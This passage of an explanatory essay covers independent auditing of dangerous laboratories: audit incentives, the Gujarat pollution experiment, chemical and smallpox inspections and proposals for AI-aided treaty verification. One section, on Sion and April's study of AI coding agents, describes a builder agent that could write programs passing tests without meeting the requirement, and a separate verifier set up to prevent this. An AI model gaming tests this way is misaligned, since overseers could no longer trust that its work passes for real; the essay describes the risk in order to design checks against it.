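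Experts are so divided that neither a funding agency nor its critics can settle the question by citing the record. This is a good reason to have someone with no stake in the research decide each case, and to publish enough about the decisions for outsiders to judge whether the reviewers are blocking too much. Supporters of outside review can also point out that the department examined only four projects in about eight years, so a similar process would delay very little research. That argument is weaker for the 2026 policy, which covers many more microbes and kinds of experiment. The number of cases will depend heavily on the guidance agencies write, and the White House has the final say over all of it.

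## What makes an auditor independent

A reviewer can work for a separate agency and still depend on the organisation it reviews for money, staff or information. Engineers who check critical software have long faced this problem, and their definitions of independence suit laboratories well. Standard 1012, from the professional engineering association IEEE (2005), describes three kinds of independence. IEEE (2025) has since issued a new edition.

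- Technical independence means that the checkers did not help to build the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools, or look for errors in any tools they share with the builders.
- Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation and decide what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the builders and the programme's managers at the same time, without anyone's prior approval.
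- Financial independence means that the builders do not control the checkers' budget.

Each kind of independence can fail while the other two hold. Checkers with their own managers and money may still work beside the builders, attend their meetings and come to share their assumptions. An outside team that tests a vaccine with the developer's animals, strain and dosing method has a similar weakness, because an error in the method would mislead both teams.

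Managerial independence suffers when one contractor runs a whole project and hires both the company that builds the software and the company that checks it. The checkers have their own staff and, in IEEE's account, a separate budget, but they report to a firm that wants the project finished. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* criticises this arrangement more strongly, pointing out that the same source funds both the builders and the checkers.

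The National Academies also found a weakness in how NASA funded its software checks. In the early 1990s, a safety office at the Johnson Space Center helped check the Space Shuttle's software. It reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme paid for part of this work. The managers whose software it criticised could therefore have cut its funding.

By these definitions, the compliance office at Homeland Security had some technical independence but little managerial independence.

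### When lying does not pay

Independence gives an auditor the freedom to report a violation, but the organisation may still gamble that nobody will find it. Suppose a laboratory gains G by falsely reporting that it follows the rules, for instance by avoiding the cost of new equipment. Let a be the chance of an audit, c the chance that the audit detects the lie, and F the penalty. Lying does not pay if:

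a × c × F > G

The American policy of July 2026 caps random audits at 25% of reports. If auditors examine that many and detect 80% of the lies in them, they catch one liar in five, so the penalty must exceed five times the gain to deter lying. A laboratory that saves $2 million by lying has to face a penalty of more than $10 million. If the auditors examined only 5% of reports, the penalty would have to exceed 25 times the gain.

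The condition assumes that a laboratory weighs what it would gain by lying against the risk of being caught. Many scientists would not lie whatever the gain, and some who would may underestimate the chance of discovery.

A heavier penalty satisfies the condition only if the laboratory cannot buy the auditor's silence. If it cannot, a heavier penalty looks like the least expensive option, since a threat requires little spending until someone carries it out. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses this problem using a chain of three parties: an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the supervisor inspects a sample of the worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the other two, a fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because lying brings no reward. If the worker can secretly reward the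 supervisor, the owner may learn nothing from the reports and so gain nothing by employing a supervisor.

Tirole thought these hidden rewards were usually something other than money. For an auditor, they might include next year's contract, a later job or the goodwill of colleagues. He also argued that long relationships make such deals easier to keep, which helps explain why organisations bring in consultants and move civil servants around.

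An auditor who finds a violation therefore stays honest only if honesty pays at least as much as the laboratory would offer for silence. The laboratory in the example would offer up to $10 million, the penalty it hopes to avoid. If a second auditor repeats 20% of the checks and never misses a violation in them, silence is worth only $8 million to the laboratory, because it still has a 20% chance of paying the penalty. If the first auditor gets no bonus for honesty, exposure must cost that auditor at least $40 million to offset the bribe, and few auditors have that much to lose.

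Repeating half the checks would reduce the largest worthwhile bribe to $5 million, and the auditor would then need only $10 million to lose. Doubling the laboratory's penalty instead would double the largest worthwhile bribe and the amount the auditor would need to lose.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, reached a similar conclusion from a formal model of shareholders, a manager and an auditor. A harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer to the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Even if audits were free and punishments had no upper limit, the shareholders would do best to stop short of maximum deterrence.

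Rewarding auditors for refusing bribes is expensive too, because nobody can tell in advance which of them would take one. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that an employer therefore has to reward honest and dishonest auditors alike. The employer may prefer to tolerate some corruption instead. This may be sensible for a company checking a manager's accounts, but much less so for a laboratory where one false report could conceal a missing pathogen.

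### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, gives strong evidence that these incentives matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required factories that might pollute heavily to hire and pay a certified auditor each year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, recommended improvements, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

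The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and could cut off water and electricity to a factory that did not submit an audit. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave most only a token review.

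The experiment covered all 473 eligible small and medium-sized factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factories had to use them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
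- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors there had not expected these checks, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

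| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Chimney dust just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney dust just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, but repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the reform applied, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

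The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Nearly all the improvement was in waste water. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

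The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones. They were also the most likely to be punished if an audit reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to punish them.

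Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure what each contributed. They had good reasons to combine them. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and write the same report, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The two-year study was also too short to show whether the people repeating the readings would eventually collude with the auditors.

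### Auditing a dangerous design

The Gujarat results are a good reason to stop laboratories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and to have someone else repeat part of the auditors' work. But laboratories that hold dangerous designs differ from textile factories in ways that make the reform harder to copy.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough for random assignment to be useful. Far fewer people can judge work on a smallpox virus or a warhead, and many of them have probably trained or worked in the laboratories they would audit. If only three teams are qualified, a laboratory can do favours for all three. The teams may also go easy on one another when they repeat each other's checks. Choosing partners at random under a two-person rule has the same problem in a small group.

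Secrecy further reduces the number of eligible auditors and can give the audited agency back the control over its auditors that random assignment removes. If that agency grants the security clearances, it can keep out a critical auditor without formally dismissing them. Another agency should therefore control the clearances, and the auditors should decide for themselves which records to open. A government that sponsors a secret weapons laboratory may not want honest reports, whereas the regulator in Gujarat did. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, that regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team.

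Repeat checks also work best on things that happen often. A factory pollutes every working day, so a second visit soon shows whether the first auditor told the truth. A theft or an escape may happen only once in several decades. If a careless laboratory has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, an auditor who wrongly approves it for ten years has a 90% chance of seeing no accident. Overseers would have to judge the auditor on more frequent events, such as alarm tests, access records and minor spills. They could also plant a harmless error in the records and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, and treat their repeat checks as a substitute for it.

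Penalties are a further difficulty. No fine could compensate for an epidemic, and a laboratory has little reason to care whether the damage is ten or a thousand times what it can pay. The deterrence condition is less demanding, because the penalty for a false report has to outweigh only the gain from lying, not the harm that might follow. But even that may be hard to arrange for a state laboratory, because a fine just moves public money between accounts, and a government will hesitate to close the only laboratory that can test a vaccine. Threats against individuals, such as losing a licence or going to prison, are more credible.

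After Gujarat's reform, about one reading in twenty was still falsely reported as compliant. That is excellent progress against water pollution, but the same rate would be less reassuring with a pathogen that could start an epidemic, because a single false report might lead to one. Audits and penalties therefore cannot replace approval before the work begins.

### Why a verifier should not make repairs

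Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that an auditor who finds a fault should report it and not fix it, even though the auditor often knows how and a fix can seem more useful than a report. Their October paper is about software written by AI agents, programs that can write, test and correct code with little supervision, and one of its principles is "Verify, do not repair". A verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder and acquires a builder's incentives, because the next test will partly judge its own work. If a team testing a vaccine suggests a new ingredient, it will want the new version to succeed.

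Under their scheme, the verifier first writes tests from the specification, without seeing the program, and locks them so that nobody can alter them. It then reads the program, which it cannot change, and adds more tests. When a test fails, the verifier tells the builder what input caused the failure, what the program did and which requirement it broke. It does not supply a correction or reveal the test, because the builder might then write a program that passes the test without meeting the requirement. The builder repairs the program, and the verifier reruns all the tests.

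*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that enforces similar limits through software permissions instead of instructions. A laboratory could do the same by giving auditors read-only access to its records.

Sion and April tested independent verification on three small programs, using 46 deliberately faulty variants. The same AI model acted as builder and verifier, but the verifier did not see the builder's conversation or tests. The builder's tests caught 85% of the faults on average over five runs, and the verifier's caught 95%. The builder had handled some subtle cases correctly without thinking to test them, so its tests would not have caught a later change that broke them. A verifier that used a different company's model did no better than the builder, though it may just have been a weaker tester.

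The experiment is modest evidence for using a fresh reviewer, but not for the rule against repairs, because none of its verifiers made repairs. The case for that rule rests on the argument about incentives, and experienced engineers do not all apply it strictly. Under IEEE's standard, software inspections should find problems without suggesting corrections. The National Academies, however, counted helping to resolve problems among the aims of verification, and saw its greatest value in constant feedback between checkers and builders. Gujarat's auditors recommended pollution controls to the factories they measured, and the reform still made the auditors much more honest.

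Barring auditors from advising on work they will later check can leave a danger in place if only the auditor knows how to remove it. A laboratory shouldn't leave an air filter broken to protect an auditor's neutrality. The auditor can explain how to fix it, and somebody else can check whether the repair worked.

Verifiers make mistakes too. In Sion and April's experiment, every finished program was correct, but a rule rejecting any program that failed a test would have blocked 14 out of 15. The main cause was a defect in the researchers' testing software, which ran some tests incorrectly. They discovered the defect when a builder disputed the results. After they fixed it, the same rule would still have blocked eight. An audited organisation therefore needs a way to contest the auditor's findings, and a third party to settle the dispute.

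### What insiders know

The main objection to outside auditors is that they understand the work less well. IEEE acknowledges that a company's internal checkers have access to people who know the system. The US Air Force told the National Academies that its checkers' findings took longer to arrive the further the checkers were from the developers' daily work. An outsider may also need months to learn how a laboratory operates, and rotating auditors every year wastes that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive, though this gives auditors and clients more time to become friends.

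The same firms in Gujarat reported more truthfully when the reform changed their incentives, so they already knew how to measure pollution. Pollution readings follow a standard procedure, but an auditor of threat research may have to judge whether an unusual experiment was necessary. An outsider who lacks the expertise may accept a poor explanation or object to a harmless experiment.

Organisations can use both internal and external auditors. The companies that wrote the Shuttle's software had internal checkers, and NASA hired two other companies to check the software again. In their 1993 model, Kofman and Lawarree assume that internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money but do not collude. They show that the best arrangement may include random external audits.

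Suppose an insider finds 90% of violations but reports only half of those, while an outsider finds 60% and reports them all. The insider then reports 45% of all violations, fewer than the outsider. If each one's chance of reporting a violation doesn't depend on whether the other reports it, together they report 78%. The combined share could be higher, because an insider who expects an outsider to check the same records has more reason to report violations. It could also be lower if the outsider relies on the insider to explain the records.

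## Outside inspection of chemical agents, smallpox and biodefence laboratories

A government can appoint honest auditors for its own laboratories, but other governments have little reason to believe them and would rather rely on inspectors from an international body. How much these inspectors may see depends on the agent.

| | Most dangerous chemical agents | Smallpox virus | Other biological agents |
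|---|---|---|---|
| What a state may hold | Up to one tonne | Stocks at two approved sites, in the United States and Russia | Whatever a peaceful purpose justifies |
| Who inspects | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | World Health Organization (WHO) | Nobody |
| What inspectors check | Quantities and uses | Safety and security | Nothing |
| Visits to undeclared sites | Yes, if another member demands one | No | No |

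### Chemical agents

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons but lets its members make small amounts of the agents to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. Its strictest rules cover the chemicals on Schedule 1, which UK government guidance (2016) describes as having a history as weapons and little or no lawful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may transfer them only to another member, which may not pass them on, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*.

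The treaty also limits where a state may make these chemicals. The rules, which India's treaty authority, NACWC, reproduces, start from one site and then allow exceptions:

- Production normally takes place at a "single small-scale facility" that the government has approved. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres.
- One other approved facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
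- Further approved facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.
- Laboratories may make less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it.

The last exception does not cover protective work. A laboratory that makes nerve agent to test gas masks must declare even one gram, while a medical research laboratory can make 50 grams, enough to kill many people, without declaring it. Research on antidotes could plausibly count as either protective or medical work.

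A state must describe a new small-scale facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins. Every year it reports how much of each chemical it made, used and kept, and why, along with how much it expects to make the next year. After members added chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2019, the OPCW (2020) told them to follow the same rules for those chemicals.

Inspectors then check the reports on site. At the small-scale facility, they mainly confirm that the reported quantities are correct and that the total is under a tonne. At the other declared facilities, they also check that each laboratory makes only what it has declared, that the amounts suit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted any of the chemicals.

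Chemicals are easier to account for than microbes because they don't multiply. The amount a laboratory has made should equal the amount it has used, lost and kept. The figures never match exactly, and a 1% error in a yearly output of 10 kg is 100 g. But they are accurate enough to show that a declared facility is not supplying an arsenal, because an arsenal is far larger. Russia, for example, declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

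The limits on sites may matter even more than the limits on quantity. Because a state may make these agents for protective purposes at only two places, a kilogram of nerve agent from an undeclared laboratory is a violation whatever its owner meant to do with it. By contrast, an undeclared stock of anthrax in a military laboratory is very weak evidence of a violation.

### What the chemical inspectors missed

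In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody smeared a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain and was living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman died that summer after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet nerve agents, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identification. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack, but Russia denies involvement.

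Soviet chemists had been developing these agents since the 1970s, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, publicly revealed the programme in 1992. The CWC's negotiators still left the agents off Schedule 1, and Russia never declared them, so the inspectors who watched Russia destroy 40,000 tonnes of old weapons were at the wrong sites to find the new ones. The one-tonne limit would not have helped either, because it is meant to prevent a stockpile large enough for war, and a murder requires far less.

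Using a Novichok as a weapon has always been illegal under the CWC, which, like the BWC, bans agents by purpose. But the production limits and the duty to declare depend on the treaty's list of chemicals. In 2019 members amended the list for the first time, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). When the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned the following year, the OPCW identified an agent that resembled the new entries but was not among them.

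Defenders had also been working with Novichoks. German journalists reported in May 2018 that Germany's intelligence service had obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s, and that several NATO countries had then made small amounts to test their protective equipment. The same month, the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said that a Czech military laboratory had made and destroyed a small amount of a similar agent the year before. This was sensible defensive work, and laboratories did not have to declare the agents because Schedule 1 did not list them at the time. But Russia had already named the Czech Republic as a possible source of the Salisbury poison, and Zeman's remarks made that claim easier to promote. Member states send the OPCW a yearly summary of their protective programmes, but inspectors don't check it.

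Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of undeclared work can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. No member used this power in the treaty's first quarter-century. A government that suspects a hidden laboratory has to know where it is, and if inspectors find no evidence there, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence.

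Patient questioning can make up for some of this. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and gave an incomplete account of its weapons. OPCW inspectors spent more than ten years comparing that account with samples and documents and asking about the gaps. They did not get full answers while Bashar al-Assad was in power, but they prevented Syria from closing the matter. In a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) accused Assad's government of trying to "conceal and mislead", and welcomed the new government's help in finding what was left.

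### The two smallpox collections

Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. The last person to die of it, a medical photographer named Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and persuaded laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over.

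Two official collections of smallpox virus remain, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at Vector, the Siberian institute that Alibek accused of working towards a smallpox weapon. Both countries also develop smallpox vaccines and drugs, so both custodians belong to dual-role organisations.

WHO oversees the research and the storage separately. Since 1999, an expert committee has supervised all work with live smallpox (variola) virus and the release of its DNA to other laboratories, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research*. The two laboratories propose experiments, and a scientific subcommittee approves them. A WHO summary of the committee's 2014 meeting notes that every live-virus project approved in the previous year extended earlier work. The committee's members come from all over the world, but WHO also lists the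 head of Vector and CDC's poxvirus chief as representatives of their institutions. Nobody else could describe the work at first hand, but including them means that the applicants are present at the committee's meetings.

The smallpox inspections follow a resolution that WHO's member states passed in 2007. Independent experts are supposed to visit each site every two years, and WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that visits usually take place after the laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance. Inspectors can then enter rooms that are otherwise hard to reach. But unlike the people who repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat, who came unannounced, they visit on a planned date, when nobody is handling the virus.

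WHO inspectors judge whether storage and research "meet the highest requirements of biosafety and biosecurity". They do not judge intent, so a well-run weapons laboratory could pass. After a visit to Atlanta, WHO (2017) reported nothing that needed immediate correction, asked for more work on some points, and stated that the report placed no responsibility on WHO.

The visits have often been late. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to Atlanta in 2009, 2012, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Inspectors did not visit Vector for four years and eight months, from February 2019 to October 2023, probably in large part because of the COVID-19 pandemic. But in September 2019 a gas explosion started a fire in one of Vector's buildings. Russian officials said there were no pathogens in the room, but WHO's inspectors did not return for another four years. They last visited Vector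 in November 2025.

Inspections of the American smallpox site came into doubt when the United States left WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) to the health secretary and the secretary of state warned that leaving would increase biosafety and biosecurity risks, and noted that WHO sets the standards for both smallpox sites and governs their inspection.

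The inspection still took place, from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) found that CDC still met international standards and that nothing needed immediate correction, though it listed areas for improvement and asked for a follow-up plan. The withdrawal has not ended inspection in Atlanta, but it has made the arrangement more fragile, because the mandate comes from an assembly to which the United States no longer belongs. The next visit is due in 2028. If an American government refused it, Russia would have a strong pretext for refusing inspection too.

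The research committee may have more serious problems. It met every year from 2017 to 2024, but WHO's list has no report of a meeting after November 2024.

### Whether to destroy the virus

WHO planned to destroy the last smallpox stocks in 1993, according to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Its member states have postponed the date ever since, usually while reaffirming that they would eventually destroy the virus. They did so again in 2011, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). In 2024 they endorsed keeping the virus for research, a decision they plan to review by 2029.

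Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, was among those who wanted to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. Smallpox vaccines use a milder related virus, so nobody needs the smallpox virus to make them, and scientists had recorded its genetic sequence by the 1990s. Routine vaccination stopped around 1980, so an escaped virus would now spread among people with little immunity. Destruction would also make violations easier to recognise, because possession alone would be proof of one, as it is for nerve agents outside their permitted sites.

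Supporters of retention reply that some government may be hiding a stock, and that drugs need testing against the real virus. They can point to two antiviral drugs that WHO lists in a 2025 report to its member states: tecovirimat, which the United States approved in 2018, and NIOCH-14, which Russia approved in 2022. Member states also credited the research with benefits during recent epidemics of mpox, a related disease.

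It is less clear how much of this required live smallpox virus. Laboratory tests showed that tecovirimat works against the virus in cell cultures. But the FDA approved it under the Animal Rule, and the main evidence came from monkeys with monkeypox and rabbits with rabbitpox, because the smallpox virus does not reliably cause the human form of the disease in animals. The drug had worked in monkeys against the monkeypox virus, which causes mpox, but in 2024 a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo found that it did not help mpox patients' sores heal any faster. It might still work against smallpox, but testing this in people would be unethical.

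The committee nevertheless agrees by consensus that WHO should keep the virus, and it wants both laboratories to develop more drugs. It has a fair case, because NIOCH-14 is a close relative of tecovirimat and doctors have seen resistance in a few patients who needed long treatment. But it recommends minimal use of live virus to develop diagnostic tests.

In July 2014, a scientist clearing out a cold-storage room on NIH's campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. The FDA had taken over the laboratory where the room was decades earlier. Virus from two of the vials could still grow. CDC destroyed the vials in 2015 while WHO observers watched.

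No inspection in Atlanta could have found the smallpox vials in Maryland, because nobody knew they were there. Both supporters and opponents of keeping the official virus collections thought the discovery helped their case. Supporters argued that if a careful government could lose track of smallpox for decades, others may have done so too, and the world needs drugs in case a vial breaks. Opponents argued that the same carelessness was a reason not to keep the virus in freezers. The discovery also showed that WHO could not have certified that the virus was gone, even if it had watched the destruction of both official collections.

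David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox not known to make people seriously ill, from commercially made DNA. They told the WHO committee in 2016 and published the work in January 2018. They hoped to make a safer smallpox vaccine, and a drug company paid for the research. Critics complained that the work also showed somebody might be able to recreate smallpox. WHO's rules forbid recreating smallpox and restrict how much of the virus's DNA other laboratories may hold, but WHO has no inspectors to enforce them outside the two sites authorised to keep the virus.

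Under the earlier test for holding a design, q, the chance of an attack, stays above zero even if both countries destroy their stocks, because someone could recreate the virus. Countermeasures therefore remain worth having. But destroying the stocks would eliminate x, the risk from the stocks themselves, and defenders would lose less by it because they could also recreate the virus in an emergency. The decision depends mostly on d, the share of the damage that only work with live virus would prevent. Tecovirimat's history suggests that d is smaller than supporters of retention imply, though the next drug might need the live virus more.

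### The agreement that failed in 2001

No other biological agent is subject to routine inspection. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but by then the weapon has existed for some time.

Members of the BWC spent more than six years trying to fill this gap. They began negotiating an additional agreement, or protocol, in 1995, and by spring 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A new inspectorate would have visited some of these sites, chosen at random, and could have investigated suspected violations. Hosts would have been allowed to restrict what the visitors saw to protect secrets.

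The United States rejected the text that July, when its three undeclared projects were still secret. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Both objections could be true, because a cheat might prepare for visitors more carefully than an honest laboratory would. Critics thought the objections contradicted each other, since a visit too superficial to uncover a weapons programme would be unlikely to uncover a vaccine recipe.

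Other governments also had complaints, and Iran and several developing countries wanted looser export controls in return for accepting inspections. But only the United States rejected the whole approach, and many countries would have accepted a flawed inspectorate in the hope of improving it. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members' five-yearly review conference broke up without agreement.

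### Declarations and visits

Members instead submit annual forms called confidence-building measures, which they introduced in 1986 and expanded in 1991. By 15 April each year, every state is supposed to report its high-containment laboratories, its biodefence programme, unusual outbreaks of disease, its vaccine plants and any past weapons programme. The commitment is political rather than legal, and in recent years only about half the members have sent in their forms. A UN office collects the forms but has no authority to check them. It has a handful of staff, whereas the OPCW has several hundred.

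The Soviet Union submitted forms in the late 1980s, when Biopreparat was at its height, but left out its weapons programme. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, Russia admitted on the form for past programmes that there had been one. The forms alone can't expose a false declaration, but they put it on record. If a defector's testimony or a satellite photograph later contradicts the declaration, the government can't claim that it was never asked.

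Some states have invited foreigners to examine their work. France held the first "peer review" in 2013, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg held a joint one in 2015. The German armed forces opened their Munich laboratory to visitors in 2016. In 2018 Georgia showed international experts around the Lugar Center, a US-funded laboratory that Russia accused of hiding weapons work. The visitors saw nothing suspicious, but Russia continued to make the accusation.

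These visits are useful for exchanging ideas about safety, and they may reassure a neighbour with no strong views. They are weak evidence of innocence, because the host chooses the laboratory and the date.

A BWC member with a serious suspicion of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia became the first to do so in 2022, when it alleged that laboratories in Ukraine with American funding were developing biological weapons. A special meeting of the BWC's members had already failed to reach a conclusion. The Security Council then rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour and ten of the fifteen members abstaining. Most governments rightly found Russia's evidence unconvincing. But Ukraine had no record of routine inspections to answer it with, and a permanent member of the council could veto any investigation into its own weapons programme.

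### Whether anyone can verify biology

Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible. The same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon. Biological inspectors also lack the stock accounting that helps chemical inspectors. A state can destroy its whole stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards from a single vial.

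Iraq is the best answer to the sceptics. After the 1991 Gulf War, it told UN inspectors that it had done only a little defensive research. The inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which microbes feed. This was far more than its hospitals could have used, and Iraq could not explain where much of it had gone. In July 1995 it admitted to having produced biological agents for weapons. The next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted to having put them in bombs and missiles. No single piece of equipment was conclusive. The inspectors succeeded because a false account has to be consistent with the purchases, the staff and the size of the buildings, and Iraq's account was not.

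Those inspectors had the backing of the Security Council and could go almost anywhere in a defeated country. Visitors to Russia had less access. American and British experts toured Biopreparat's institutes in 1991 and left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts denied it. A later agreement on mutual visits collapsed within a few years, and the visitors never got into the Russian military's own biological laboratories. Inspectors can learn a lot from a laboratory that says it makes vaccines if they can return, ask for records and interview the staff, but a powerful state can refuse all three.

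A reasonable aim for biological inspections is to make cheating riskier. Sceptics sometimes expect them to certify that a country has no biological weapons, which no inspectorate could do. The OPCW cannot certify this for chemical weapons either, and few people think it should close. If one visit had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden programme, and each visit were an independent test, five visits would have a 67% chance. The real figure would be lower, because a trick that fools the first team will often fool the next. Visits also could not detect a programme at an undeclared site unless the agreement allowed investigations on suspicion, as the 2001 draft did.

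### The proposal for verification with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead a campaign against violations of the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He thinks AI will not solve the verification problem, and that treaty members should use the speech to win American support for more modest improvements.

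The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by someone who has attended Biological Weapons Convention meetings for 29 years, points out that the US government never published a plan. In December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested at a lunchtime event in Geneva, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), that AI could help governments fill in their annual forms, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He did not raise verification until his final paragraph, which did not mention AI. According to The Trench, the American speakers sidestepped a question about how to make sure that such a system works and keeps members' confidence.

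Some of the suggestions are good. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification system that members have not agreed to, but could help them collect and compare information. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, thinks AI could help oversee laboratories, now that they keep more detailed digital records. It also recommends distributed ledgers, shared records that no single party can secretly alter. Such a ledger would have clearly shown that Ivins had entered a shipment of anthrax three years late, but not whether the entry was true.

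If concealed weapons work is rare, most of the projects flagged by screening published research will be harmless. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 research projects conceal weapons work, and that an AI system flags 90% of those and only 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 1,009 projects, of which 9 conceal weapons work. This greatly helps an analyst who would otherwise have to read all 100,000. But more than 99% of the flagged projects are harmless, and to find out which ones, somebody has to visit laboratories or see their records, which the BWC gives nobody the right to do. Screening would also miss a competent weapons programme, which would not publish its work.

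It also matters who controls the system. If the United States built it, trained it and decided what counted as suspicious, other members would be relying on a verifier controlled by one of the inspected states. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept its findings about their laboratories, however good the software was, just as the United States would not accept a Chinese system's findings about NBACC.

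Meanwhile BWC members have been negotiating about verification again, in a working group they set up in 2022. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the group had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text by the end of August 2026. The group has made less progress than that figure suggests, because it works by consensus, nothing binds anyone until all the members accept the whole report, and the remaining disputes include sanctions and the role of consensus itself. Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

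The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Even if the session succeeds, it will not create an inspectorate, because the draft would set up another working group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. In August the United States was still questioning the words "legally binding".

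## Checking a claim about a design without seeing the design

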